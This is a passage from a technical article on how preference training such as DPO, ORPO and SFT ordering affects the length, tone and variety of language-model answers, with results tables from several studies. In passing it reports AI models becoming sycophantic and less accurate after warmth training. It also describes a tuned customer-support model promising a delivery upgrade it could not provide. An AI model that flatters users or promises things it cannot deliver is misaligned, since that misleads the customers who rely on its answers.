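DPO needs this division less because comparing each answer with the reference model cancels much of the effect of length, but some of it remains. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, C's total rises by 1 and A's by 0.4, so the longer answer moves the margin more. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) corrects for this sensitivity and reports answers 10% to 40% shorter, with better overall performance.

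Developers can also divide DPO's log-probability ratios by answer length and keep the reference model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, does this for several open models. It also describes DPO as already length-normalised, but the original formula is not. For one of the models, OLMo-2-7B, it sets β to 5. Because the ratios are divided by length, this is equivalent to a β of 0.1 in the original formula for a 50-token answer, and 0.01 for a 500-token answer.

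DPO doesn't always double the length of answers, as it did in Park and colleagues' experiments. In the SimPO experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers averaged 1,899 on AlpacaEval's length measure before training and 1,837 after ordinary DPO. The model already wrote long answers, and its preference pairs consisted of its own responses. The length term also made less difference in these experiments, changing DPO's length-controlled win rate by between −0.6 and +2.3 points across four set-ups.

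### Training for shorter reasoning

These corrections are meant to stop length from distorting a preference for something else. Since 2025, many researchers have made brevity itself the goal, especially for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Mathematics suits such experiments because a program can check the final answers, so researchers can pair two correct solutions that differ mainly in length.

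In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solve each problem in a set 16 times. They kept only the problems it solved every time, then marked the shortest solution as chosen and the longest as rejected. They trained the model on about 800 examples with LCPO, their own preference loss, which is designed to learn length preferences from little data. The table shows results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of easier word problems.

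| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 4,223 | 91.8% | 1,677 |
| SFT | 91.0% | 3,844 | 89.4% | 805 |
| DPO | 92.0% | 2,823 | 92.8% | 1,059 |
| SimPO | 91.8% | 3,750 | 92.9% | 1,687 |
| LCPO | 91.4% | 2,033 | 93.0% | 796 |

On MATH-500, DPO reduced tokens by a third and correct answers by one out of 500. SFT reduced tokens by 9% and correct answers by six. LCPO reduced length by half and correct answers by four, a difference small enough to be chance. On GSM8K, SFT shortened solutions by half, but it was the only method in the table that lowered accuracy. Hong and colleagues warn that DPO and SimPO depend heavily on their settings, so DPO's lead over SimPO may not hold elsewhere.

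Waheed, Mitra and colleagues (2025) got almost the opposite result for SFT and DPO in *Less is More Tokens*. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen model to reason more briefly, and tested it on problems including some from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 3,050 | 35.0% | 6,360 |
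| SFT | 75.4% | 474 | 8.4% | 864 |
| DPO | 86.0% | 3,062 | 25.0% | 6,584 |
| SFT, then DPO | 88.8% | 2,745 | 31.7% | 5,724 |

Here SFT cut the solutions' length by about 85% and badly damaged accuracy, while DPO did not shorten them. The difference from Hong and colleagues' results probably lies in the chosen solutions. Hong and colleagues used the model's own shortest solutions, while Waheed and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compress long solutions written by other models, removing 79% to 91% of their length. SFT taught the model to imitate this telegraphic style, in which it evidently could not reason well. DPO may have widened the gap between the two solutions in each pair without making the compressed one likely enough for the model to generate. That would fit the displacement experiments, but token counts can't confirm it. Adding DPO after SFT restored most of the lost accuracy and length.

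In early 2025, the Chinese AI lab Moonshot tried several methods, including DPO, for making a short-reasoning version of its Kimi k1.5 model. For DPO, it marked the shortest correct solution as chosen and longer ones as rejected. The long-reasoning version scored 96.2 on MATH-500 and 77.5 on AIME, and the best short-reasoning results were 94.6 and 60.8. With several methods in use, these figures don't isolate DPO's contribution. But like the results of Waheed and colleagues, they suggest that shortening the reasoning lowers accuracy more on hard problems, so a test made up of easy questions could leave most of the loss undetected.

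Reinforcement learning can shorten reasoning without any preference pairs. *DLER* (2025) cuts off solutions at a token limit, so a model must finish within it to earn the reward for a correct answer. In one experiment with a small dataset, this reduced length by 55% but lowered accuracy on some tasks. Merging some of the trained weights back into the original model restored the accuracy and kept a 47% reduction in length. The paper found that the choice of optimisation algorithm mattered more than the design of the length penalty.

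Omissions matter less when a model shortens its reasoning than when it shortens a reply to a customer, because a checker accepts a correct numerical answer no matter how many steps the model left out.

### A brand voice from 500 pairs

The guide that supplied the shipping question also shows how to train a tone of voice. OpenAI invented a company called Good Vibes Corp, which wants energetic and friendly customer service. Starting from ten questions, GPT-4.1 mini generated 490 related ones and then answered each of the 500 twice. OpenAI instructed the model to be an "outrageously friendly and enthusiastic support agent" for the chosen answer, and to be terse and factual, without empathy or politeness, for the rejected one.

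The two styles were far apart. In one pair, a customer asks when a gadget will arrive. The chosen reply greets an "awesome friend", uses four different emoji and asks for an order number or email address. The rejected reply is "Provide your order number for delivery status."

OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO on 400 preference pairs, for two passes at β = 0.1, and set aside another 50 pairs for validation and 50 for testing. In both training and testing, OpenAI told the model only that it was a customer-support assistant. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for enthusiasm from 0 to 4. A polite reply without obvious enthusiasm scores 2, and one with an exclamation mark, an emoji or an upbeat phrase can score 3. The average score rose from 2.525 before training to about 2.98 after.

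This works well as a tutorial, and the model did become friendlier, but the experiment leaves out the comparisons a developer would most want to see. The same model wrote the chosen answers by following a one-sentence instruction, so the obvious alternative is to keep the instruction and skip the training. OpenAI didn't score that option or try SFT on the 400 chosen answers, so the gain of 0.45 shows that DPO can change the tone but not that it was a good way to do so.

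The test is also narrow. The code doesn't shuffle the questions before splitting them into training and test sets, so nearly all the test questions are variations on one about faster shipping. The result is more impressive in one respect because training barely covered that topic, but it doesn't show how the model would answer an angry customer who wants a refund. OpenAI gives no margin of error. The average of 50 whole-number scores cannot be 2.525, so either the judge gave fractional scores or the average covers a different number of replies.

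Nobody checked whether the friendlier replies were still accurate, though the one example OpenAI prints gives some reason to. A customer asks whether an order that is still being processed can be delivered faster. Before training, the model replied that this depends on the store's policies. After training, it said there was "a good chance we can upgrade your delivery speed" and offered to check the order's status, although the test gave it no store policy and no way to look up an order. The new reply is warmer, but it also makes a promise. The judge's instructions were to reward proactive help, with no requirement that the help be possible.

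Pairs like these make such a change more likely, because an agent told to be outrageously friendly will probably offer more help than one told to have no empathy. A cleaner dataset would contain the same correct answer written in both styles, much like the pair that isolated conciseness.

### Warmth and accuracy

Training a model on warmer replies may make it less accurate, even when only their tone has changed. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, which GPT-4o had rewritten to sound warmer without changing their meaning. The trained models made more factual errors. The study used supervised fine-tuning, not preference optimisation.

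The researchers tested the models on four sets of questions with checkable answers. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, and the original models had error rates between 4% and 35%. The gap in error rates between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question.

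A customer might write, "I'm having an awful week. The parcel left this morning, but I can still change the address, can't I?" The results suggest that a warm model is more likely to say yes.

Several checks support the view that warmth was responsible. Warm replies were shorter than the originals, but accounting for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except for the smallest model's, so training had not simply damaged the models. In the most useful check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, which shows that fine-tuning on a new style does not by itself make a model less accurate.

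It is less clear that a friendly tone alone causes the problem. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), prints the instructions for rewriting the replies, which forbid new bullet points, emoji and changes to the facts, but call for reassurance, comfort and validation of the user's feelings. A model that learns to validate feelings may well drift into endorsing false beliefs, though the two are different. A style limited to contractions and a cheerful greeting might reduce reliability much less, so the 7.43 points may not apply to it.

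The study doesn't test whether DPO would have the same effect. It could, since raters may reward warmth when it conflicts with accuracy, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too sycophantic. But comparisons also offer a remedy that warm demonstrations alone do not, because a developer can pair a warm reply that corrects the user with an equally warm reply that agrees, and mark the correction as chosen. Ibrahim and colleagues propose something similar, training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, though they leave open whether it would work.

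*Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a 2025 Stanford student project by Justine Breuch and Rafael Cardoso Ferreira, used DPO to train a model to write in different styles. They had another model rewrite UltraFeedback's chosen answers to sound authoritative, persuasive or sycophantic, and kept the original rejected answers. They then compared six versions of a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on a set of benchmarks. On accuracy, the SFT version beat the other versions 78% of the time, compared with 68% for the persuasive DPO version, 40% for the sycophantic one and 30% for the authoritative one.

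This drop is hard to attribute to the styles, because DPO on the ordinary UltraFeedback answers also lowered the figure, to 56%. That run used a β of 0.1, whereas the styled runs used 0.0075 and stopped after 100 steps because longer training produced garbled text. Large changes are likely at such a low β, whatever the style. The project is more useful as a warning to measure accuracy after style training than as an estimate of how much any style lowers it.

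### Instructions, SFT and DPO compared

A developer who wants a particular style can ask for it in the instructions, demonstrate it with SFT or teach it with comparisons. None of these experiments tried all three methods on the same style. Hong et al. and Waheed et al. compared SFT with DPO for brevity, and Ibrahim et al. compared SFT with instructions for warmth. Reward models can have strong biases towards bold text and lists, but there is even less evidence on layout because none of the training experiments changed it while keeping everything else the same.

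Instructions are a strong option when the style is easy to describe. "Use a numbered list for three or more steps" takes one line, and the shop can change it without retraining the model. The shop can also use different instructions for different customers. Simulated users with known tastes preferred answers steered this way 68% of the time. Good Vibes Corp's entire dataset depended on the model's ability to follow a style instruction.

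If the instruction proves unreliable, SFT is the simplest next step because it needs only the chosen answers, which preference pairs already contain. OpenAI's guide recommends SFT for producing a specific format and lists tone as a suitable use for both SFT and DPO. Waheed and colleagues' results show that SFT can change style dramatically.

The same results are the best argument against relying on SFT, which copies the demonstrated style whether or not the model can still do the task in that style. Training on a comparison between two of the model's own correct answers requires less, because the model can already write both and only has to learn to write one of them more often. Hong and colleagues found DPO clearly better than SFT on MATH-500 in this situation. A developer whose model already writes good short answers 20% of the time is usually in the same situation.

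Instructions also have drawbacks. Waheed and colleagues found that their models for problems with images sometimes did not follow the requested answer format, so they needed another model to check the answers. Ibrahim and colleagues used the instructions from the rewriting step to ask three models that had not been trained to be warm to respond warmly, and accuracy fell. The falls were generally smaller and less consistent than after SFT, but reached 14 points for one model when users stated false beliefs. If the instructions also produced less warmth than training did, part of their apparent advantage comes from the responses being less warm.

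It is sensible for the shop to start with an instruction, which will often be enough. DPO is worth the extra trouble if the model keeps returning to its old style, or if the shop can't describe the style it wants but can recognise it when comparing two replies. With either method, the shop should test the new replies on questions where the friendly answer and the correct answer differ, such as the one about the parcel that left this morning.

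## Experiments on variety: whether one acceptable answer displaces the others

After preference training for brevity, the shipping model might still write a numbered list now and then, or stop writing lists altogether. To find out, researchers give a model the same prompt many times and measure how much its answers differ.

### Measuring variety in ten answers

Suppose the shipping model answers the question ten times before preference training and ten times after. Before training, two of its answers are sentences like A, five are lists like B and three are warm paragraphs like C. After training, nine are sentences and one is a list. All twenty answers are correct, and no two have exactly the same wording.

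| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct wordings | 10 | 10 |
| Kinds of answer | 3 | 2 |
| Effective number of kinds | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Average similarity in meaning | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The effective number of kinds accounts for how evenly the answers are spread across kinds. It is the exponential of the entropy, $-\sum p \ln p$, where $p$ is each kind's share of the answers. A value of 3 means the answers are as varied as if they were split equally among three kinds.

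To calculate entropy, someone has to sort the answers into kinds. Researchers often avoid this by using an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then calculating how similar the lists are. A similarity of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The last row gives the average similarity over all 45 pairs, assuming 0.9 for two answers of the same kind and 0.7 for two of different kinds.

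Measures of variety in wording and in meaning can disagree in real models too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories from a pretrained model with stories from its fully trained version. The score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Wrong answers also count as variety, so a fair test of whether acceptable answers displace one another has to leave them out. If one of the three paragraphs before training had been a wrong answer, the effective number of kinds would have been 3.4 instead of 2.8.

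### Which stage of training removes variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison of variety after SFT and after RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The summaries were much more alike after RLHF than after SFT, in both wording and meaning. A third measure, based on contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the RLHF model's summaries more highly.

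In initial tests on general instructions, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues saw no meaningful loss of variety, perhaps because their measures work better on short texts than on long ones. They also tried a stronger KL penalty, which in theory should preserve more of the SFT model's variety. The stronger penalty reduced both quality and variety, so the trained models were probably not close to the theoretical optimum.

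Karouzos and colleagues followed a newer family of open models, Olmo 3, through each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics to fiction. The Think version writes out its reasoning before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly. The table shows how much of the pretrained model's variety in meaning remained after each stage.

| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After final reinforcement learning |
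|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

SFT removed more variety than DPO in both versions, so preference training caused only part of the loss. DPO then removed over a third of the remaining variety in Instruct, but only about a tenth in Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that SFT had left little for DPO to remove in Think, whose demonstrations came from just two other models. Instruct's demonstrations came from more sources, but its SFT also started from Think's SFT checkpoint, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

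Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers compared the loss of variety among all answers with the loss among correct ones. About 83% of the loss remained among correct answers on a test of following format instructions, and 57% to 64% remained on mathematics. On two sets of programming problems, 38% and less than 10% remained. The address question is probably closest to the format test, because a model can phrase and arrange a correct reply in many ways.

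### Whether different models give the same answers

If every model settles on the same answer, users can't get variety by switching models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page about success.

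A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret, because answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues gave only one reference point, answers to unrelated prompts, which had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compares answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-prompt pairs in one of the original tests. The repetition is therefore real, but smaller than the original comparison makes it look.

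Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 50 times each, and sorted the answers by what they compared time to. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river. Among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86.

People have been comparing time to a river since ancient Greece, so the models may reflect human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers as a baseline, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Neither study compared the same models before and after preference training, so the metaphor's popularity could come from pretraining, SFT or preference training.

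### Why equally good answers lose ground

In theory, preference training leaves the odds between two answers unchanged if their rewards are equal. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) come close to testing this in *Diverse Preference Optimization*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person, giving a first name, city of birth and occupation in JSON. Valid output earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, so the reward favored no particular name. DPO on pairs of valid and invalid outputs should have fixed the format without changing the distribution of names.

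Before training, 46% of 10,000 outputs were valid, and they contained about 1,390 different first names. After online DPO, in which the model generates new training answers as it learns, nearly all the outputs were valid, but they contained only about 1,160 different names. Online DPO therefore narrowed the model's choice of names, because twice as many valid outputs would otherwise have contained more of them. Offline DPO, which uses answers sampled in advance, produced about 2,280 different names. Lanchantin and colleagues report variety as a percentage of valid outputs, which makes offline DPO look less varied than the untrained model. Much of that drop could come from the larger number of valid outputs, since names repeat more often in a longer list.

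Human raters may not give equally correct answers equal rewards in the first place. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people also reward familiar text. They write the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \lambda\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where λ is the strength of the bias and the reference model's probability stands for familiarity. At the optimum, two answers with the same true reward then have their reference odds raised to the power $1+\lambda/\beta$. If λ equals β, the shipping model's odds of a sentence over a list go from 2:5 to 4:25, although customers would find the two equally useful.

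The researchers tested for this bias on 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct. The raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a pretrained model gave it a higher probability per token. The estimates of λ were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the pretrained model. This supports the idea, but two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may well be more predictable. A bias in comparisons also can't explain the variety Olmo 3 lost during SFT, before it had learned from any preferences.

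Reward models could add their own differences between equally good answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from reward models and language-model judges. The scores correlated less strongly with human ratings among answers that people rated about equally good, and among answers that people disagreed about. Some weakening is inevitable, because any imperfect judge has more trouble ranking answers that differ less. The correlations also don't show the size of the gap between a reward model's scores for two equally good answers, which training magnifies.

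### Changing the loss or the pairs

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) traces the problem to β, which controls how strongly training discourages answers that are unlikely under the reference model and how strongly it favors spreading probability over many answers. A low β weakens both effects, so the optimal model exaggerates majority preferences.

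Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives the second job its own setting, α. The optimal odds become

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} \times (\text{odds of the vote})^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary DPO. With a 60-to-40 vote for the sentence and β = 0.1, the shipping model would write the sentence 23 times as often as the list at α = 0.1, 4.8 times as often at α = 0.2, and 1.4 times as often at α = 1, which is close to the vote's ratio of 1.5.

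Developers can already get more varied answers by raising the temperature, a sampling setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, but high temperatures soon produce nonsense. Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model on dialogue preferences and compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO at a raised temperature, using three measures of variety and three of quality. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off for all nine pairings of a variety measure with a quality measure. Quality still fell when α was very high. The researchers suspect that many disagreements in the data are random errors, in which case exaggerating the majority's choice a little helps.

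Lanchantin and colleagues keep the DPO loss and change how the pairs are picked. The usual method pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) sorts the answers into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, then pairs the rarest answer in the first with the most common answer in the second. If A, B and C all scored highly, DivPO would choose A, because the SFT model writes it least often.

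For the invented people, every valid output counted as equally good, so DivPO mostly paired rare valid outputs with common valid ones. With online training, it produced about 5,190 different first names in 10,000 outputs, more than four times as many as online DPO, and nearly all the outputs were valid.

Another task was to list five words for a story with a given title. DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's, and the reward model scored them 6.4% lower. For "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model used 31 distinct words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. DivPO's lists used 58 distinct words and had the same average score. The advantage shrank when Lanchantin and colleagues had Llama write a paragraph from each list. At the same setting, stories based on DivPO's lists used only 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's.

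### Asking for variety in the prompt

Changing the prompt takes less compute than retraining the model. A model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same joke each time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues instead asked for five jokes at once, each with its probability. They had people rate pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
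|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list gave almost all of the improvement, while for poems and stories the probabilities seemed to help more. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method does about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o reached 93% coverage with the plain request and 78% with the original prompt from *Verbalized Sampling*.

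Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a metaphor, for example by asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. With their strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that a language model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, though this increase could be due to chance. The trained models can evidently still produce the rarer answers, at least for creative requests.

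A list lets one user choose, but it doesn't make a service's replies more varied unless the software picks a different item for each user.

### When one form is better

A customer who wants to change an address reads only one reply. If every customer gets the same clear sentence, they lose nothing by not getting a numbered list instead. The shop's staff also know what customers have been told, and the shop can check the wording once. Narrowing to one form does harm here only if the model settles on the wrong form or if customers need different forms. If they need different forms, the shop should match the reply to the customer, because random variation would often give people the form they don't want.

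Narrowing can also improve the typical answer. On easy and medium mathematics problems, Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary DPO did better than the more varied alternatives. Variety helped on hard problems when the model had many attempts, because a model that keeps repeating a failing approach never succeeds. With 128 attempts at the hardest school problems, Soft Preference Learning outperformed DPO by 10%. Variety could likewise help an agent that can safely retry a failed task.

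Karouzos and colleagues measured the effective number of different stories in sets of 16 samples. It was 6.9 for pretrained Olmo 3 and about 2.6 for the fully trained versions. Yet a language-model judge preferred the fully trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. Someone who wants one bedtime story is better off with a fully trained model, but a teacher who wants 30 different writing prompts may not be.

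Consistency is usually better for shop policies, safety instructions, data in a fixed format and routine calculations. Variety is more useful for brainstorming, fiction, invented test data and repeated attempts at a hard problem. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 35,000 real chatbot requests using GPT-4o, which classified 75% as allowing several valid answers. The share of users who want several may be lower, because the open-ended group includes requests to explain a concept. Most people making those requests probably want one good explanation, and a different one only if the first doesn't help.

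Contested questions need variety within each answer. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A model that matched these shares would tell one user in ten that tax cuts for the wealthy are best, without mentioning the alternatives. A model that explained all four options every time would serve each user better, even though its answers would barely vary from one sample to the next.

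## Experiments on the order: preference training after supervised fine-tuning

Olmo 3 lost much of its variety during SFT, before preference training began. The effect of preference training therefore depends partly on the model it starts with. Developers usually run SFT first, but only some of their reasons come from experiments.

### Why SFT usually comes first

Sebastian Raschka gives several practical reasons for this order. After SFT, a model already follows the conversation format and responds as an assistant, so the comparisons can focus on finer distinctions. Its samples are plausible enough to make informative pairs, and it can serve as the reference model. The team can also use it as a baseline to see what preference training improved or damaged. Raschka adds that not every preference objective mathematically requires this order.

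The argument about the reference model comes closest to being mathematical. DPO and classic RLHF both measure change against a reference model, but their formulas work equally well if that model has only had pretraining. At the theoretical optimum, a poor reference model need not matter much. If 99 people in 100 prefer answer A to a scrap of web text, then at β = 0.1 this preference multiplies the reference model's odds of A over the scrap by about $10^{20}$, enough to make up for almost any initial disadvantage. Whether real training on a limited number of pairs gets near that optimum is an empirical question.

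SFT produces more informative pairs partly because it makes acceptable answers more common. After SFT, the shipping model makes mistakes 5% of the time, so two random samples are both acceptable about 90% of the time. A pretrained model that gave an acceptable answer only 5% of the time would produce such a pair once in 400 attempts, and labelers would spend nearly all their effort rejecting bad answers. This matters less when the pairs come from other models, as they do in UltraFeedback. SFT also provides a baseline, but this is only a convenience.

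OpenAI's developer documentation recommends SFT on "a subset of your preferred responses", followed by DPO. It states that this "can significantly enhance model alignment and performance" but gives no measurements to support the claim. The advice concerns models such as GPT-4.1, which could already follow instructions, so the recommended SFT is a second round. OpenAI's Good Vibes Corp example skipped this round. OpenAI has since closed the fine-tuning platform to new users.

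### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, asked how a developer with a fixed number of training examples should divide them between SFT and DPO. They trained pretrained models on up to 20,000 examples, using all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of them for SFT and the rest for DPO. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with smaller versions down to 1 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school mathematics problems.

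Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With larger budgets, the best mixtures contained more comparisons. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

These budgets count a preference pair as one example, although it contains two answers. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore also compared costs. With GPT-4o as the annotator, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011. In published estimates for human annotators, a demonstration costs between one and two times as much as a comparison. Under most of the price ratios they tried, spending more on comparisons gave better results once the model had received some SFT.

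DPO worked badly without SFT. Applied directly to the smaller pretrained models, it produced little or no improvement on any task. The larger models got better at summarizing and following instructions when given enough data, but improved only modestly at mathematics. Moving less than 10% of the budget to SFT raised results on mathematics and similar tests by 15% to 20%. Instruction following improved more gradually as the share of SFT grew.

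To find out why, the researchers read 50 answers to mathematics problems. The pretrained model often replied with a single word or phrase when the instructions asked for step-by-step working in a set format. DPO alone got it to show some working but not to follow the format. A little SFT before DPO fixed the problem, and lowering β helped slightly. This fits the explanation that the trained model was kept too close to the reference model, which tended to answer without any working.

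This is good evidence that models of up to 8 billion parameters need some SFT before DPO, at least for a task whose format they rarely produce unprompted. All the runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and training all the weights might give different results. The experiments varied only the amount of SFT, not the order, so they don't show that SFT before DPO is better than the reverse.

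### What the later stage undoes

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, tried both orders. Each stage minimises its own loss and ignores the other's, so the later stage can undo the earlier one. They prove that, for some datasets, DPO followed by SFT leaves the final model a fixed distance from the best compromise between the two losses, however long training lasts. The proof doesn't show how often this happens, and it covers the less common order.

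In experiments with Pythia-1B, the final model favoured whichever loss came last. When DPO came first, the final model still favoured the SFT data, even after five passes of DPO and only one of SFT. When SFT came first, the model did better on the DPO loss than models trained on both objectives together, but generally worse on the SFT loss. The two sets of runs used different reference models and therefore different DPO losses, so comparing them doesn't show which order is better overall.

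Fernando and colleagues compared three ways of training on both objectives together. The simplest minimises a weighted sum of the two losses at every step. ALRIGHT trains on one of the losses at random at each step, and MAXRIGHT trains on whichever is further from its best achievable value. They compared all three with SFT followed by DPO on Llama-3-8B, using 24,000 demonstrations written by GPT-4 and 6,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. The table gives the range across three ways of dividing training between the losses. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

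| Training | Win rate against the dataset's chosen answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 57% to 66% | 72.7% to 73.2% |
| Weighted sum | 82% to 88% | 72.3% to 73.5% |
| ALRIGHT | 86% to 88% | 72.7% to 75.5% |
| MAXRIGHT | 84% to 87% | 72.4% to 74.2% |

The MMLU scores overlap, and each alternating method did slightly worse than sequential training in one of the three settings. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) rates the forgetting in this work as low, at about 2% on MMLU.

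The gap in win rates is much larger, but forgetting may not fully explain it. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and GPT-4 had written the demonstrations. Asked what goes in a tackle box, the sequentially trained model replied, "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks. And maybe a worm." The ALRIGHT model gave a full paragraph. Most likely, DPO on casual dialogue had replaced the thorough style that the SFT data taught and the judge rated highly. If so, a judge that favored casual replies might have reported a smaller gap. The jointly trained models also stopped training once they reached a target, while the sequential ones had no such rule and may have trained for too long.

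Still, mixing some demonstrations into preference training is a precaution that can add little training time. Alternating between the losses took only slightly longer than running the two stages separately, although training on their weighted sum took up to 58% longer.

### Merging the stages with ORPO

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) remove the separate SFT stage in *ORPO*. They had noticed that SFT of OPT-350M, a small model, on only the chosen answers in Anthropic's dialogue data also made the rejected answers more likely. Chosen and rejected answers share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so training on one also raises the probability of the other.

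Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a penalty for this to the usual SFT loss. For each preference pair, the loss is

$$-\log p(w) \;-\; \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(w)}{1-p(w)}-\log\frac{p(l)}{1-p(l)}\right)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the exponential of an answer's average log-probability per token. The first term is SFT on the chosen answer $w$. The second grows as the odds of the rejected answer $l$ rise relative to those of $w$, and λ sets its weight. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes that averaging over tokens also corrects for length. The loss has no reference model, so each batch needs half as many passes through a model as DPO.

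Suppose the short answer A is chosen over the warm paragraph C, and their tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.8 and −0.6. Then $p$ is about 0.45 for A and 0.55 for C, which gives odds of 0.82 and 1.22. With λ = 0.1, a value that Hong, Lee and Thorne used for Mistral 7B, ORPO's loss pushes A's average log-probability up about eight times as hard as it pushes C's down. DPO pushes equally hard on the log-probabilities of both answers. ORPO is therefore mostly SFT, with a mild penalty for the rejected style. Its upward push on the chosen answer resembles the SFT term that Razin and colleagues used to prevent likelihood displacement.

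A reward model judged answers from small OPT models trained either with ORPO or with one pass of SFT followed by DPO. The table shows how often ORPO's answer won.

| Model size | Anthropic dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42% | 49% |
| 350 million | 49% | 51% |
| 1.3 billion | 71% | 58% |

ORPO was no better than DPO on the smaller models but clearly better on the largest. With the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, ORPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 6.35%, compared with 0.78% for SFT followed by DPO.

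At 7 billion parameters the comparison is less convincing. The researchers couldn't evaluate the output of their own Llama-2 model trained with SFT and DPO, so their two-stage set-up may not have been a strong baseline. Another team's two-stage model, Zephyr β, started from the same Mistral model as one of the ORPO models but used additional SFT data. It won 10.99% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 11.33% for the ORPO model, a difference well within the margin of error.

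ORPO, which merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage, also made repeated answers to the same prompt more alike than DPO did. For Phi-2, the average similarity between answers was 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80 with DPO. For Llama-2, the scores were much closer, at 0.90 and 0.89.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

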